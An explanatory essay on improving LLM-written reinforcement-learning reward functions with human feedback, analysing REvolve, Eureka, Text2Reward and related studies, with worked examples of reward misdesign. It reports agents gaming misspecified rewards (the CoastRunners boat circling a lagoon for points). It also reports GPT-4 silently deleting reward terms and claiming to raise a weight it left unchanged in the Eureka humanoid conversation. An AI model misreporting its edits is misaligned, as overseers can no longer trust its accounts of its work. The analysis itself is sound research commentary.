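# Refining LLM-written reward functions with human feedback: methods, evidence, and the cost in labour and time

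## What problem does the feedback loop solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent receives a number after every step and, over many attempts, shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function, and somebody has to write it. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give that job to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and to let people watch the resulting behaviour and say what should change. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) did this for a simulated car, a simulated humanoid and a robotic hand.

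### A car, its reward and its policy

At each step, the car's state consists of its last four camera frames and six sensor readings, such as speed and steering angle. The car then takes one of 66 possible actions, each combining one of 33 steering angles with the throttle on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and a rollout is a recorded run of the policy. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps unless the car crashes or breaks the speed limits first.

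Hazra and colleagues compared the LLM's work with a reward function designed by human experts, which adds up four terms. The speed term is 1 between 9 and 10.5 metres per second and negative outside that band. The distance term is 0.5 when the road is clear for 6 metres ahead and turns negative as an obstacle gets closer. The other two terms reward staying near the intended path and penalize jerky steering. In the simplest version, all four terms have equal weight.

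Put some numbers in. A car on the path at 10 metres per second, steering steadily on a clear road, earns about 0.64 per step. With an obstacle 3 metres ahead it still earns 0.39 if it holds its speed, but only 0.05 if it has slowed to 6 metres per second. Taken one step at a time, then, braking looks like a mistake. What makes braking worthwhile is that training does not maximise the reward for one step. It maximises the return, the sum over the whole run:

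$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 that makes later rewards count slightly less. A full run at 0.64 per step adds up to about 64 after discounting. A crash ends the run and loses all the remaining rewards, which is far more than the third of a point per step that the car loses by braking.

So the designer writes small payments, and the learning algorithm works on their sum. A good deal can go wrong between the two.

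### Rewards that add up to the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each lap to hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

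The learning algorithm worked correctly here. DeepMind (2020) explains the case as one of reward shaping, which means adding a term to the reward to guide learning towards an outcome that the agent would otherwise seldom reach. The reward for targets should have drawn the boat along the course, but the boat could collect it repeatedly, and this changed which policy was best. A "potential-based" shaping term avoids this defect by rewarding the change in a fixed score of the agent's state, so a boat that returns to where it started loses what it gained on the way out.

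Reward functions for driving can fail in the same way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared two drives under nine published reward functions. In one, the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward, presumably because the rewards for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

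Getting that order right is not enough either. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a parked car 0 and a crash −10 (these numbers are invented). A car that completes one trip in eleven and crashes on the other ten averages exactly 0, which makes it as good as a parked car. Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for all nine reward functions. None of them set it at safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest broke even at 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.)

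According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, existing standards such as ISO 26262 do not define safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward.

Expertise does not protect people much either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 expert practitioners a toy task on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward functions written by 53 percent of the experts failed to encode the task. Many experts scored how good each action was in each state and forgot that the algorithm would add up the scores. If the reward for quenching thirst is too high, for instance, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

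### The reward design problem

Hazra and colleagues state the difficulty as a search, using a 2009 formulation that they credit to Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. It has four ingredients: a model of the world $M$ (the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next), the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all possible reward functions, a policy $\pi$, and a function $F$ that grades rollouts. Write $\pi(R)$ for the policy that comes out of training on reward function $R$. The aim is to find

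$$R^* = \underset{R \in \mathcal{R}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta_{\pi(R)}}\left[F(\theta)\right]$$

A reward function's fitness score measures its quality. It is the average grade of rollouts $\theta$ drawn from a policy trained on that function, and $R^*$ is the reward function with the highest score.

A reward function is judged only by the behaviour it produces, however elegant or ugly its code is. In REvolve, $F$ also returns the evaluators' written comments. The formula can't maximise text, so REvolve gives the comments to the LLM as advice on what to write next.

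Most modern machine learning works by calculating how a small change in each setting would affect the result, then adjusting every setting in the direction that improves it. This requires a differentiable $F$, which a human evaluator does not supply. An evaluator who watches two clips and picks the left one has no formula for that choice, and cannot say how much better they would have liked the result with a 1 percent larger steering penalty. Writing $F$ by hand would remove only part of the obstacle, because the penalty affects $F$ only through an entire training run. The remaining option is to propose reward functions, try them and keep the better ones.

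Hazra and colleagues argue for involving people rather than having a programmer write $F$, because anyone able to write a good fitness measure could write a good reward function just as easily. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The argument seems overstated. For the humanoid, their own automatic measure is average forward speed if the robot stays upright for 1,000 steps, and zero if it falls. That measure takes one line to write but would make a poor reward, because an untrained robot that always falls would get zero whatever it tried. The argument is much stronger for driving, where success is hard to define.

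People can often still recognise good driving. Hazra and colleagues appeal to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words. There is experimental support for using such judgements in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were unsure how to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, from 900 of their own choices between pairs of short clips. They also found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that it is hard to tell whether a single action in a single state is good when the body is so unlike a human one, which is a reason to show whole stretches of behaviour.

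However, people can recognise only what they can see. Christiano and colleagues dropped the standard penalty for large joint torques from their robot tasks because a viewer cannot see torque. A similar limit should apply to driving. Half a minute of video shows whether a car steers smoothly, but it can hardly show whether the car crashes once in a thousand kilometres or once in a million. The published rewards did worst on crash rate.

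### Once around the loop

The cycle begins with a task description in ordinary language. For the car, Hazra and colleagues asked for 1,000 steps without a crash, smooth driving, a speed between 9 and 10.5 metres per second and a position near the centre of the road. They also listed the variables the reward function could use, such as speed, recent steering values and distance to the nearest object ahead. The LLM, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4, writes the function in Python. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses it to train a policy in the simulator.

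Next come the rollouts. Evaluators watch clips of 30 to 40 seconds in pairs, choose the better one or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work. The choices are score feedback, because the system later converts them into a number. The ticked boxes become text feedback. Both go back to the LLM together with the old program, and it writes a revision. (REvolve keeps a whole population of programs and breeds new ones from the fitter members.)

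In one example, the evaluators were satisfied with the car's speed, lane keeping, turns and collision avoidance, but not with its steering. GPT-4 identified the bonus for smooth driving and rewrote it to use the square of the variation in steering, so that small corrections would be penalised less and large swings much more. The new program is then used for training, and the cycle repeats.

Experts have long done something similar by hand. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a reward, trained on it, watched the result and adjusted, and 92 percent of the 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had used trial and error for their latest reward function. In the feedback loop, an LLM rewrites the reward and evaluators watch the result. The loop therefore shares a known weakness of the manual process, since a reward tuned against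 one learning algorithm may suit only that algorithm. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 68 percent of the experts had overfitted in this way. Knox and colleagues do accept revisions that follow from a better understanding of what the task requires. The comment "The steering is jerky" may well lead to such a revision if the designer had not thought about passengers. But if the steering is jerky because the policy needed more training, the same comment leads the LLM to change a reward function that was fine.

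### Where the feedback goes

A person's judgement can change the reward program, the scores attached to recorded steps, or a learned model of what people prefer.

REvolve changes the code of the reward function. An edit to the smoothness bonus applies to every step of every later run that uses the edited function, and anyone who reads Python can see the edit.

Changing the recorded scores is a more local operation. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, take a recording of an agent's steps and add a feedback score $\hat{r}_t$ to the reward that the environment gave for each one:

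$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \hat{r}_t$$

A final policy then learns from the altered recording. In their method LLM-HFBF (human feedback bias flagging), an LLM checks the feedback scores for bias and replaces those it judges biased. In one example, the environment's reward for a step is 0.73 and the feedback score is 0.0. The LLM flags that score as biased and suggests 0.3, which raises the step's reward to 1.03 under the formula. The program that produced the 0.73 does not change. The "human" scores in these experiments were simulated with hand-written rules.

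Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model, a neural network that learns from human choices to predict which behaviour people prefer. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the process into four repeating phases: collect rollouts, ask for preferences between segments of them, fit the reward model, and train the policy on the model's rewards. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips of one or two seconds. The network assigns a reward $\hat{r}$ to every step, and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the totals $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ for the two clips: $P(1 \succ 2) = e^{\hat{R}_1} / (e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2})$. A clip that is one point ahead should win about 73 percent of the time. Fitting means adjusting the network until these predictions best match the recorded choices,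 and calculus can guide the adjustment because the network, unlike a person's judgement, is differentiable. The network can then score every step without anyone watching, so people needed to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. But the network is fitted only to the behaviour that people have compared so far. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, in a test with computer-generated choices, the agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

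## How does REvolve turn human judgements into new reward functions?

REvolve is an evolutionary algorithm, which means it keeps many candidate solutions at once, makes new ones by altering or combining old ones, and favours those that do well. The candidates are reward functions written as Python programs. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 of them, the system trains a policy on each, and evaluators compare rollouts of the policies. GPT-4 then writes 16 more based on the better programs. Each round of 16 is a generation. Hazra and colleagues used five generations in the first version of their paper, from June 2024, and seven in the version published in 2025.

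Evaluators judge the videos without seeing the code, and REvolve passes on their judgements as a number and a few lines of text. The number helps determine which reward functions GPT-4 works on next. GPT-4 never sees the videos, so it relies on the text to work out what to change.

### Sixteen programs on thirteen islands

GPT-4's training data may well have included published reward functions for AirSim, the driving simulator in these experiments, so the model could have repeated one. Hazra and colleagues therefore left the simulator's name out of the prompts and renamed its variables. That seems a partial safeguard at best, because a request for smooth driving at a set speed without crashes still resembles a lot of published work.

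Each program returns the total reward for a step and a labelled list of the reward's components, such as the amounts for speed and for distance to the next obstacle. The labels make it easy for GPT-4 to rewrite one component later without changing the others.

After evaluators have judged the policy trained with a reward program, REvolve stores the code, the policy, the fitness score and the text feedback as one record. It places the record at random in one of 13 sub-populations, or "islands". REvolve combines programs only with others on the same island, though it occasionally moves one to another island. This separation is meant to stop one early success from taking over the collection before other approaches have had time to improve.

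Sixteen programs are few for 13 islands. If the system picks an island for each program independently, on average about 3.6 islands start empty and another 4.8 hold a single program. Only four or five have the two parents that a crossover needs, and the published pseudocode has no rule for the others. An island that starts with one program becomes a population only if enough new programs survive.

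### From choices between clips to a fitness score

The evaluators watch two clips and choose the better one or call a tie. To turn these choices into fitness scores, Hazra and colleagues use the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. Before a comparison between policies A and B, their scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ give an expected result for A:

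$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

With equal scores, the expected result is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points it is 10/11, which means odds of ten to one. After the evaluator has chosen, A's score moves towards the actual result:

$$\sigma_A' = \sigma_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 if the evaluator preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. $K$ is 32, so no single choice can change a score by more than 32 points.

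Suppose A, B and C all start at 1500, and an evaluator prefers A to B. A gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and rises to 1516, while B drops to 1484. The evaluator then compares A with C, which is still at 1500. A's 16-point lead gives it an expected result of 0.523, so a second win adds 32 × 0.477, or about 15.3 points, and raises A to 1531.3. A would have dropped 16.7 points if it had lost, and 0.7 points if it had tied, because a tie counts as 0.5, slightly below A's expected result.

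The curve for $E_A$ is the one that Christiano and colleagues used to fit their reward model, but on a different scale, with one point of reward in their formula corresponding to about 174 Elo points. Their neural network could score clips that nobody had watched, whereas Elo scores only policies that people have compared. However, using Elo means that REvolve has no second network to train or interpret.

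REvolve asks evaluators to choose the better of two clips instead of marking each out of ten. Hazra and colleagues argue that this reduces the bias of individual evaluators, since a strict marker and a generous one can still agree on which of two cars drove better. Marks can also drift over time. In the first generation, a car that stays on the road may look impressive and get a 7. Five generations later, when every car stays on the road, the same driving might get a 4. The system would then compare new programs against the old, generous marks and throw out some that were better. Choosing between two clips avoids this because evaluators don't have to keep their marks consistent across generations.

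In Elo, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so if evaluators compared policies only within each generation, every generation would average exactly 1500, however much the driving had improved. REvolve therefore also has evaluators compare policies from different generations, which puts all the policies on one scale. If a new policy D enters at 1500 and beats A, which is rated 1531.3, D gains 17.4 points, slightly more than for beating an equally rated policy, and A drops to about 1514.

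Elo scores only rank policies within the same collection, so, as Hazra and colleagues point out, a score from a REvolve run can't be compared with one from a different method until evaluators have seen the two policies side by side. Evaluators' preferences can also change over time, even if they compare policies from different generations. If they care mainly about crashes at first and mainly about comfort later, they would judge some of the earlier pairs differently if they saw them again.

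The scores are also rather noisy. The order of matches has a small effect. If A beats B and then B beats A, they should end up level, but B finishes 3 points ahead because it won when its score was lower. Chance has a much bigger effect. In the June 2024 version, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each per generation, which gives each of the 16 new policies about a dozen matches if every pair sets a new policy against an old one. If a new policy is exactly as good as its opponents, and they all have scores of 1500, its score after a dozen matches will typically be about 45 points away from 1500 by luck alone. A real lead of 45 points means that evaluators prefer the policy 56 percent of the time. Differences of that size between individual policies probably should not count for much.

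### What the text feedback consists of

Evaluators tick boxes in an interface that lists aspects of the driving, marking which ones they find satisfactory and which need improvement. A template then joins the marked items into text, which is the paper's "natural language feedback".

Evaluators can tick items on a list in seconds, and the wording is the same for everyone, so GPT-4 doesn't have to interpret phrases like "a bit nervous around corners". But whoever designs the list decides which complaints can reach the LLM. An evaluator who thinks the car waits too long before pulling out at a junction has to record this under speed or turning, or leave it out. If they choose turning, GPT-4 would receive only the comment that the turns need improvement, without an explanation of how. Hazra and colleagues name more open-ended feedback as a direction for future research.

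### Choosing the parents

To produce a new program, REvolve chooses with equal probability between mutation, which changes one parent program, and crossover, which combines two. It then picks an island, favouring those with a higher average fitness score, and picks the parent or parents from that island, again favouring higher scores. It does this 16 times per generation.

How strongly the system favours better programs depends on the weights. If the weights are simply the Elo scores, the preference is very weak. A policy rated 1550 should win 64 percent of its matches against one rated 1450, but its score is only 7 percent higher, so the system would pick the better program 107 times for every 100 times it picked the worse one. The preference also depends on the starting rating of 1500, which is arbitrary. If ratings had started at 100, the same human judgements would have left these two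 policies at 150 and 50, and the system would pick the better program three times as often as the worse one. With raw Elo weights, the pressure towards better programs has to come mostly from the rule that decides which new programs stay.

### What GPT-4 does with them

Classical genetic programming changes code at random, which usually makes a program worse or breaks it. Hazra and colleagues have GPT-4 make the changes because, they argue, an LLM has some common sense about driving and can use the feedback.

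For a mutation, GPT-4 receives one parent program with its text feedback and must modify a single reward component. For a crossover, it receives two parents with their feedback and must combine their best-performing components. But the evaluators' ticks do not measure how well each component performs. They may show that the lane keeping was good, and GPT-4 then has to guess which lines of the program produced that behaviour.

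In the earlier steering example, the template turned the ticked request for smoother steering into text, which joined the parent program in the prompt. GPT-4 then wrote a new reward function that squared the variation in recent steering values.

Squaring the variation in steering penalises large swings more heavily relative to small corrections, so a swing ten times as large now incurs a hundred times the penalty. Whether the penalty for a given swing rises or falls depends on the units, because squaring turns a variation of 2 into 4 but a variation of 0.5 into 0.25. If the simulator records steering on a scale where the variation rarely exceeds 1, the new line penalises nearly all jerky steering less than before, unless GPT-4 also raises the weight of the component. Nobody knows whether this plausible edit will produce the smoother steering the evaluators asked for until the system has trained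 a policy on it and people have watched the result.

Hazra and colleagues also print a pair of smoothness lines to illustrate mutation. The parent program has

`smoothness_reward = np.exp(-temp * abs(angular_velocity_z))`

and the child has

`smoothness_reward = np.exp(-temp * np.mean(steering_diffs))`

The function `np.exp(-x)` equals 1 when $x$ is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as $x$ grows, and `temp` sets how fast. In the parent, $x$ depends on how quickly the car is rotating, so a car loses part of its bonus for smooth driving even when it takes a corner perfectly with the wheel held still. In the child, $x$ depends on the average change between recent steering values. The car in the corner now keeps the full bonus, and a car that wobbles along a straight road loses some of it. This small edit makes the function penalise unsteady steering instead of turning, and a designer might easily need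 a few videos to notice the difference.

### Good parts and a bad sum

REvolve's printed example of a crossover is more troubling, although it appears to combine the best parts of both parents. One parent penalises a collision with −1 and the other with −100. The child takes the −100 penalty from the second and its speed and distance components from the first.

However, all these programs add up their components and clip the total to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a car hits an obstacle at the ideal speed. The parent with the milder penalty gives it 1 for speed, almost nothing for distance and −1 for the collision, which makes about 0. In the child, the sum is about −99, which is clipped to −1. The hundredfold penalty therefore lowers the reward by only one point, on a single step. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from the collision ending the run, since a reward of 1 on every step adds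 up to about 100 after discounting at 0.99.

The clipping does more damage at the top end. The child's distance component is 1 whenever the road is clear for 20 metres. That alone brings the total to the maximum, so the speed component can add nothing. A car that parks with a clear road ahead of it would earn as much per step as one that drives at the ideal speed, with less risk of a crash. The improved smoothness line has the same problem: on any step where speed and distance already add up to more than 1, a bonus for smooth steering changes nothing. (The printed examples omit some components, which could alter these sums, and the programs that Hazra and colleagues trained may well differ from the ones they print.)

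On their project page, Hazra and colleagues present readable code as a safety advantage, because people can scrutinise each component and how the program adds them up, and adjust them if necessary. A few lines of arithmetic can reveal a clipping problem in readable code, but not in a neural network. However, a reader who checks the components one by one will miss the problem, because each line is sensible on its own and the problem arises when the components are added together.

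A related weakness is that GPT-4 also has to choose constants such as `temp`. In *R*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) use an LLM to evolve the structure of the reward function and a separate step to tune its parameters on pairs of trajectory segments. Automatic critics, rather than people, label those segments by vote.

### Which new programs stay

Once the evaluators have judged the 16 new policies, the system compares each fitness score with the average of the island that the parents came from. It keeps the program if the score is at least as high as that average and discards it otherwise. Hazra and colleagues chose the average over the maximum to preserve diversity. For example, if an island has two programs that score 1510 and 1530, the system keeps a new program that scores 1522, even though one of the older programs is better, and the average rises from 1520 to 1520.7. It discards a new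 program that scores 1518. Because the scores are so noisy, many of these outcomes must be due to luck.

According to the paper, the rule ensures that the average score on each island keeps rising. Adding a score at or above the average cannot lower the average, so this is correct as long as the scores already on the island don't change. But under standard Elo, older policies lose points when newcomers beat them, so an island's average can fall even though its cars drive exactly as before.

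The pseudocode has no step for removing a program from the database. The original 16 enter untested and remain possible parents throughout the run. Later programs that score too low are never added, and the text feedback on them is discarded. An evaluator who carefully marks everything wrong with a car that drives terribly has probably wasted the effort, because GPT-4 will never receive the comments. That seems a pity, since failures can be informative.

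Programs also migrate between islands, so a good idea can spread. The paper says only that this happens "periodically", and the pseudocode omits it, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone has to choose how often programs move and how many. The choice could matter, because constant migration would turn the 13 islands into one population, while without migration two given programs from the first generation would have only a 1 in 13 chance of being on the same island, where they could be combined by crossover.

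REvolve stops after the last planned generation, or earlier if a policy reaches the fitness score of human drivers. It then returns the policy with the highest score. Hazra and colleagues note that this is the best policy in the database, not necessarily the best possible one. Its score is also likely to be slightly too high, because the highest of a hundred or so noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised.

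### Why keep the runners-up?

Eureka, an earlier system in which an LLM writes reward functions, uses a greedy search. It generates a batch of candidates, keeps only the best and asks the LLM for variations on it. Text2Reward, another such system, writes one function at a time and checks whether it improves on the last.

Suppose one program produces a car that holds its lane at the right speed but steers jerkily, and another produces a car that steers smoothly at half the speed. The evaluators prefer the first. A greedy search discards the second, so the LLM has to work out smooth steering again from the comment that the steering needs work. If it fails, every later attempt builds on a descendant of the jerky program. Hazra and colleagues call this premature convergence. They also consider discarding the other programs wasteful, because those took as much training as the winner. REvolve can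 keep both programs and, if they end up on the same island, cross them.

This requires no extra training, since both methods train the same number of policies per round, and the larger database takes only a little more storage. But REvolve makes few attempts per island. Its 16 new programs per generation come to about 1.2 for each island, or eight or nine over seven generations, before any fail the test. A greedy search uses all 16 attempts to improve its best program. REvolve still outperformed Eureka in the driving experiments, although Hazra and colleagues gave Eureka human feedback too. The greedy approach would be expected to work better if designing a reward were mostly a matter of refining one good idea.

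The REvolve paper also reports an ablation on the driving task, comparing the full system with versions that use only crossover or only mutation. The full system did best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. This fits the argument for keeping runners-up, because crossover, unlike mutation, needs them. It also suggests that the first 16 programs already contained many of the parts of a good reward function, and that the harder job was combining the right ones.

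However, some of crossover's lead may come from extra information, because its prompt gives GPT-4 two programs and two sets of feedback instead of one of each. Adding the comments on a second program to the mutation prompt would be a simple test. The ranking may not be very reliable either. In the June 2024 version, Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve and Eureka with a single random seed each because training was expensive. If they ran the ablation the same way, a repeat could put mutation ahead of crossover.

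## How do written comments change a reward program?

REvolve's evaluators tick boxes on a fixed list. In three earlier systems, all from 2023, a person types a comment in ordinary words, and an LLM changes the reward in response. The systems differ in how much of the reward the LLM may change. An LLM that may change more of it can meet more kinds of request, but it can also break more of the reward.

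### Adjusting ready-made terms

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the LLM the least freedom. They wrote a set of simple reward terms in advance, for a simulated four-legged robot and for a robot arm with a human-like hand. GPT-4 could choose among these terms and set their numbers, but it could not invent new ones. The reward has the form

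$$R = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i(r_i)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target, $n_i$ turns that distance into a non-negative number, and $w_i$ sets how much weight that number gets. For body height, $r$ is $h - \psi$, the actual height minus the desired one. Raising a paw could work the same way. If GPT-4 has set the target for a paw at 10 centimetres and the person types "Lift it even higher", GPT-4 only has to replace the 10 with a larger number.

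The person's words go through two prompts. In the first, GPT-4 describes the desired motion by filling in template sentences, and in the second it turns that description into code. Without the first prompt, GPT-4 often made commonsense mistakes. When asked to open a drawer, for example, it tended to reward the drawer being open but not the hand moving to the handle.

This system uses a planner instead of reinforcement learning. The planner replans the robot's next movements at every control step using the current reward, so the person sees the effect of a comment almost at once. Yu and colleagues got the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four instructions, each given in response to what the robot was doing at the time.

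Yu and colleagues report that their system reliably handled 90 percent of 17 tasks, against 50 percent for a system that combined ready-made skills. But only two of those tasks include a follow-up remark, so the figure mostly measures how well GPT-4 handles a first instruction. The moonwalk is a demonstration by the researchers, who ran no study with outside participants.

### Rewriting the whole program

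In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the entire reward function in Python. After each training run, a person watches a video of the rollout and sees the learning curve, which shows how the success rate rose during training. They don't see the code. They can write any comment, which goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 may then change any line of the function.

The learning curve is a sensible addition, because a viewer who sees it still climbing has some reason to suspect that a jerky robot just needs more training. However, the general users Xie and colleagues have in mind may not read the curve that way.

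In one experiment, the instruction was to make a simulated four-legged robot called Ant lie down. It did, but the instruction had not specified which way up. The person commented that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and after another round of rewriting and training, it lay the right way. Typed comments probably work best in cases like this, where the person knew what they wanted all along but noticed that the instruction was ambiguous only when they saw the result.

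The other experiment used a harder task, in which a robot arm must pick up a cube, put it on top of another cube and let go. GPT-4 wrote three starting programs with a worked example from a different task in the prompt, and three without one. Each then went through two rounds of comments. The success rate rose from zero to almost 100 percent for the programs written with the example. The gain was smaller for the others, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the starting code. On similar tasks, the programs written with an example divided the job into stages (approach, grasp, lift), while the others just added up the rewards for all the stages. It is much harder to tell from a video that a program should have had stages than to see that the arm never lets go of the cube.

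Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. Even without looking at the code, they knew what reward programs tend to leave out, so their comments were probably more useful than an outsider's. They also did not test having GPT-4 rewrite the program twice without comments, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

### Four comments on a running humanoid

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a greedy search that usually runs without human comments. In each round, the search uses a hand-written success measure to pick the best of 16 reward programs. GPT-4 then receives automated feedback listing the values of each reward component and of the success measure at intervals during training. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, the success measure is forward speed.

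In one experiment, a person's comments replaced the automated feedback, and GPT-4 wrote only one program per round. The paper's appendix contains the whole conversation of four comments and five programs.

The first reward program rewarded forward speed and deducted for using energy, pushing joints to their limits and falling. The robot learned to move in forward squat jumps. The commenter pointed this out and asked for running, so GPT-4 added a bonus for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a bonus for an upright torso. The robot trained with the revised program alternated its legs, but the commenter called the result a "duck walk" because the torso was so low.

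GPT-4 then doubled the weight of the upright bonus, added a bonus for height, and penalised a low torso by setting the running total to −1 whenever the torso was below 1 metre. This time the robot hopped on one foot. After the comment about hopping, GPT-4 added penalties for unequal use of the legs and for fast rotation. It also deleted the low-torso penalty and the height bonus without mentioning it. It claimed to increase the upright bonus but left the weight at 2. In response to a request in the fourth comment, GPT-4 restored the low-torso penalty but not the height bonus.

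That last comment is about the reward program, and whoever wrote it had compared the new version, or at least GPT-4's description of it, with the old one. Ma and colleagues say they kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that they would not require expertise, but someone who saw only videos could not have written this one. That person would have had to wait for the next robot to crouch and then repeat the complaint. REvolve requires each mutation to modify a single component, which would have prevented the deletion if GPT-4 had obeyed the rule.

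Some of the new lines do not measure what their names suggest. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses entries 54 and 55 of the robot's list of measurements. According to the code in GPT-4's prompt, those entries are forces at two joints, and the foot sensors come later in the list. The line also adds up its count over all the robots training in parallel, so every robot receives the same deduction regardless of which ones jumped. These mistakes may have helped, because running, unlike walking, has a moment in every stride when both feet are off the ground, and a working penalty would have discouraged the running that the commenter wanted.

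The bonus for alternating the legs has a different problem. It is the difference between two joint positions at a single moment:

`leg_difference = torch.abs(obs_buf[:, 12] - obs_buf[:, 13])`

The prompt doesn't name the joints, but even if these entries were the left and right legs, a robot could collect the full bonus by holding one leg forward and the other back for the whole run. It could do this while hopping on one foot.

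According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a comment must be turned into code that compiles, runs and reflects what the person meant. A computer can check the first two. Text2Reward runs each new program and returns any error messages to GPT-4. This cut the share of faulty programs from 10 percent to nearly zero. The foot penalty would pass this check, which doesn't test whether the code reflects what the person meant.

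The robot still got better at running. It is unclear how much of this improvement the comments caused, because training involves chance and each program apparently had one training run. The second robot alternated its legs, as the comment requested, although the line of code meant to produce this could not detect alternation.

### Did people prefer the result?

Ma and colleagues then asked 20 students from outside the project to compare two videos in random order. One showed the humanoid trained with the help of comments, and the other showed it trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority of the students preferred the humanoid trained with comments, though it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

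If all 20 people had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked a given video only about 2 percent of the time, so this result is unlikely to be luck. The commented version is also impressive because it came from only five programs, whereas Eureka's usual search tries 400 for each task (five separate runs of five rounds, with 16 programs each). The comments made the robot worse by the automatic measure, which counts only speed.

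All 20 students watched the same two robots, so the study is much stronger evidence about those robots than about the method. Another conversation might have ended with the duck walk. The comparison also does not show that the comments had to come after the videos. A third robot, trained with a request for a natural, upright gait in the original task description, would have shown whether watching and correcting added anything.

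### Comments from participants

The students in the Eureka study gave only a preference. In three studies from 2026, participants wrote or spoke corrections, but in each study their comments changed something other than a reward program.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants, five of them novices with robots, watched a simulated robot arm beside a second clip showing the behaviour it should have produced, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They typed a correction, which the robot used to update its internal representation of the task. It then learned the task using this representation and demonstrations. The fixed target makes it easy to measure whether a correction worked. However, it also means that participants only had to describe the difference between two clips, without having to notice for themselves that something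 was wrong, as the person watching the Ant did.

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), participants corrected a robot on two tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a box upright on a shelf. A vision model checks each step of the robot's attempt. If a step fails, the participant sees the failure and gives a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system then updates a file of skills and builds a new policy from it. Participants therefore comment only on failures the vision model catches. If the robot stood the cup upright but nearly knocked over a glass on the way, participants would not comment on the near miss unless one of the checks covered it.

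Participants in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) watched 20 short videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, gesturing as it spoke. They rated each gesture from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add a comment such as "arms barely moved". An LLM condensed the comments into one description, and the researchers trained the gesture-generating model further on the ratings and this description. The updated model generated the gestures in the next group of videos. A mistake like GPT-4's deleted penalty would be much harder to find in such a model than in a reward program.

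### From "it leans too far forward" to a number

Suppose an evaluator watches a running humanoid and types "it leans too far forward". The LLM has to turn this into code, and Eureka's humanoid program already contains a suitable line:

`upright_torso = 1 - torch.abs(1 - obs_buf[:, 10])`

Entry 10 measures how closely the torso points upwards. It equals the cosine of the angle of lean $\theta$, and so does the whole expression. It is 1 for a vertical torso, 0.98 at 10 degrees and 0.87 at 30 degrees. Leaving out the other terms, the reward per step is

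$$R = v + w\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $w$ is the weight of the posture term. The comment implies that $w$ should go up, but not by how much.

The robot might learn either of two gaits, running at 6 metres per second with a lean of 30 degrees or at 5.5 metres per second with a lean of 10 degrees.

| Weight $w$ | Fast gait, 30° lean | Upright gait, 10° lean |
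|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.87 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 7.73 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 10.33 | 10.42 |

If GPT-4 doubles the weight from 1 to 2, as it did after the duck walk, the leaning gait still earns more, and a training algorithm that finds both gaits will pick it. The other gait earns more only when the weight exceeds about 4.2. Someone reading the code would see that GPT-4 had acted on the comment, but the robot would still lean as it walked.

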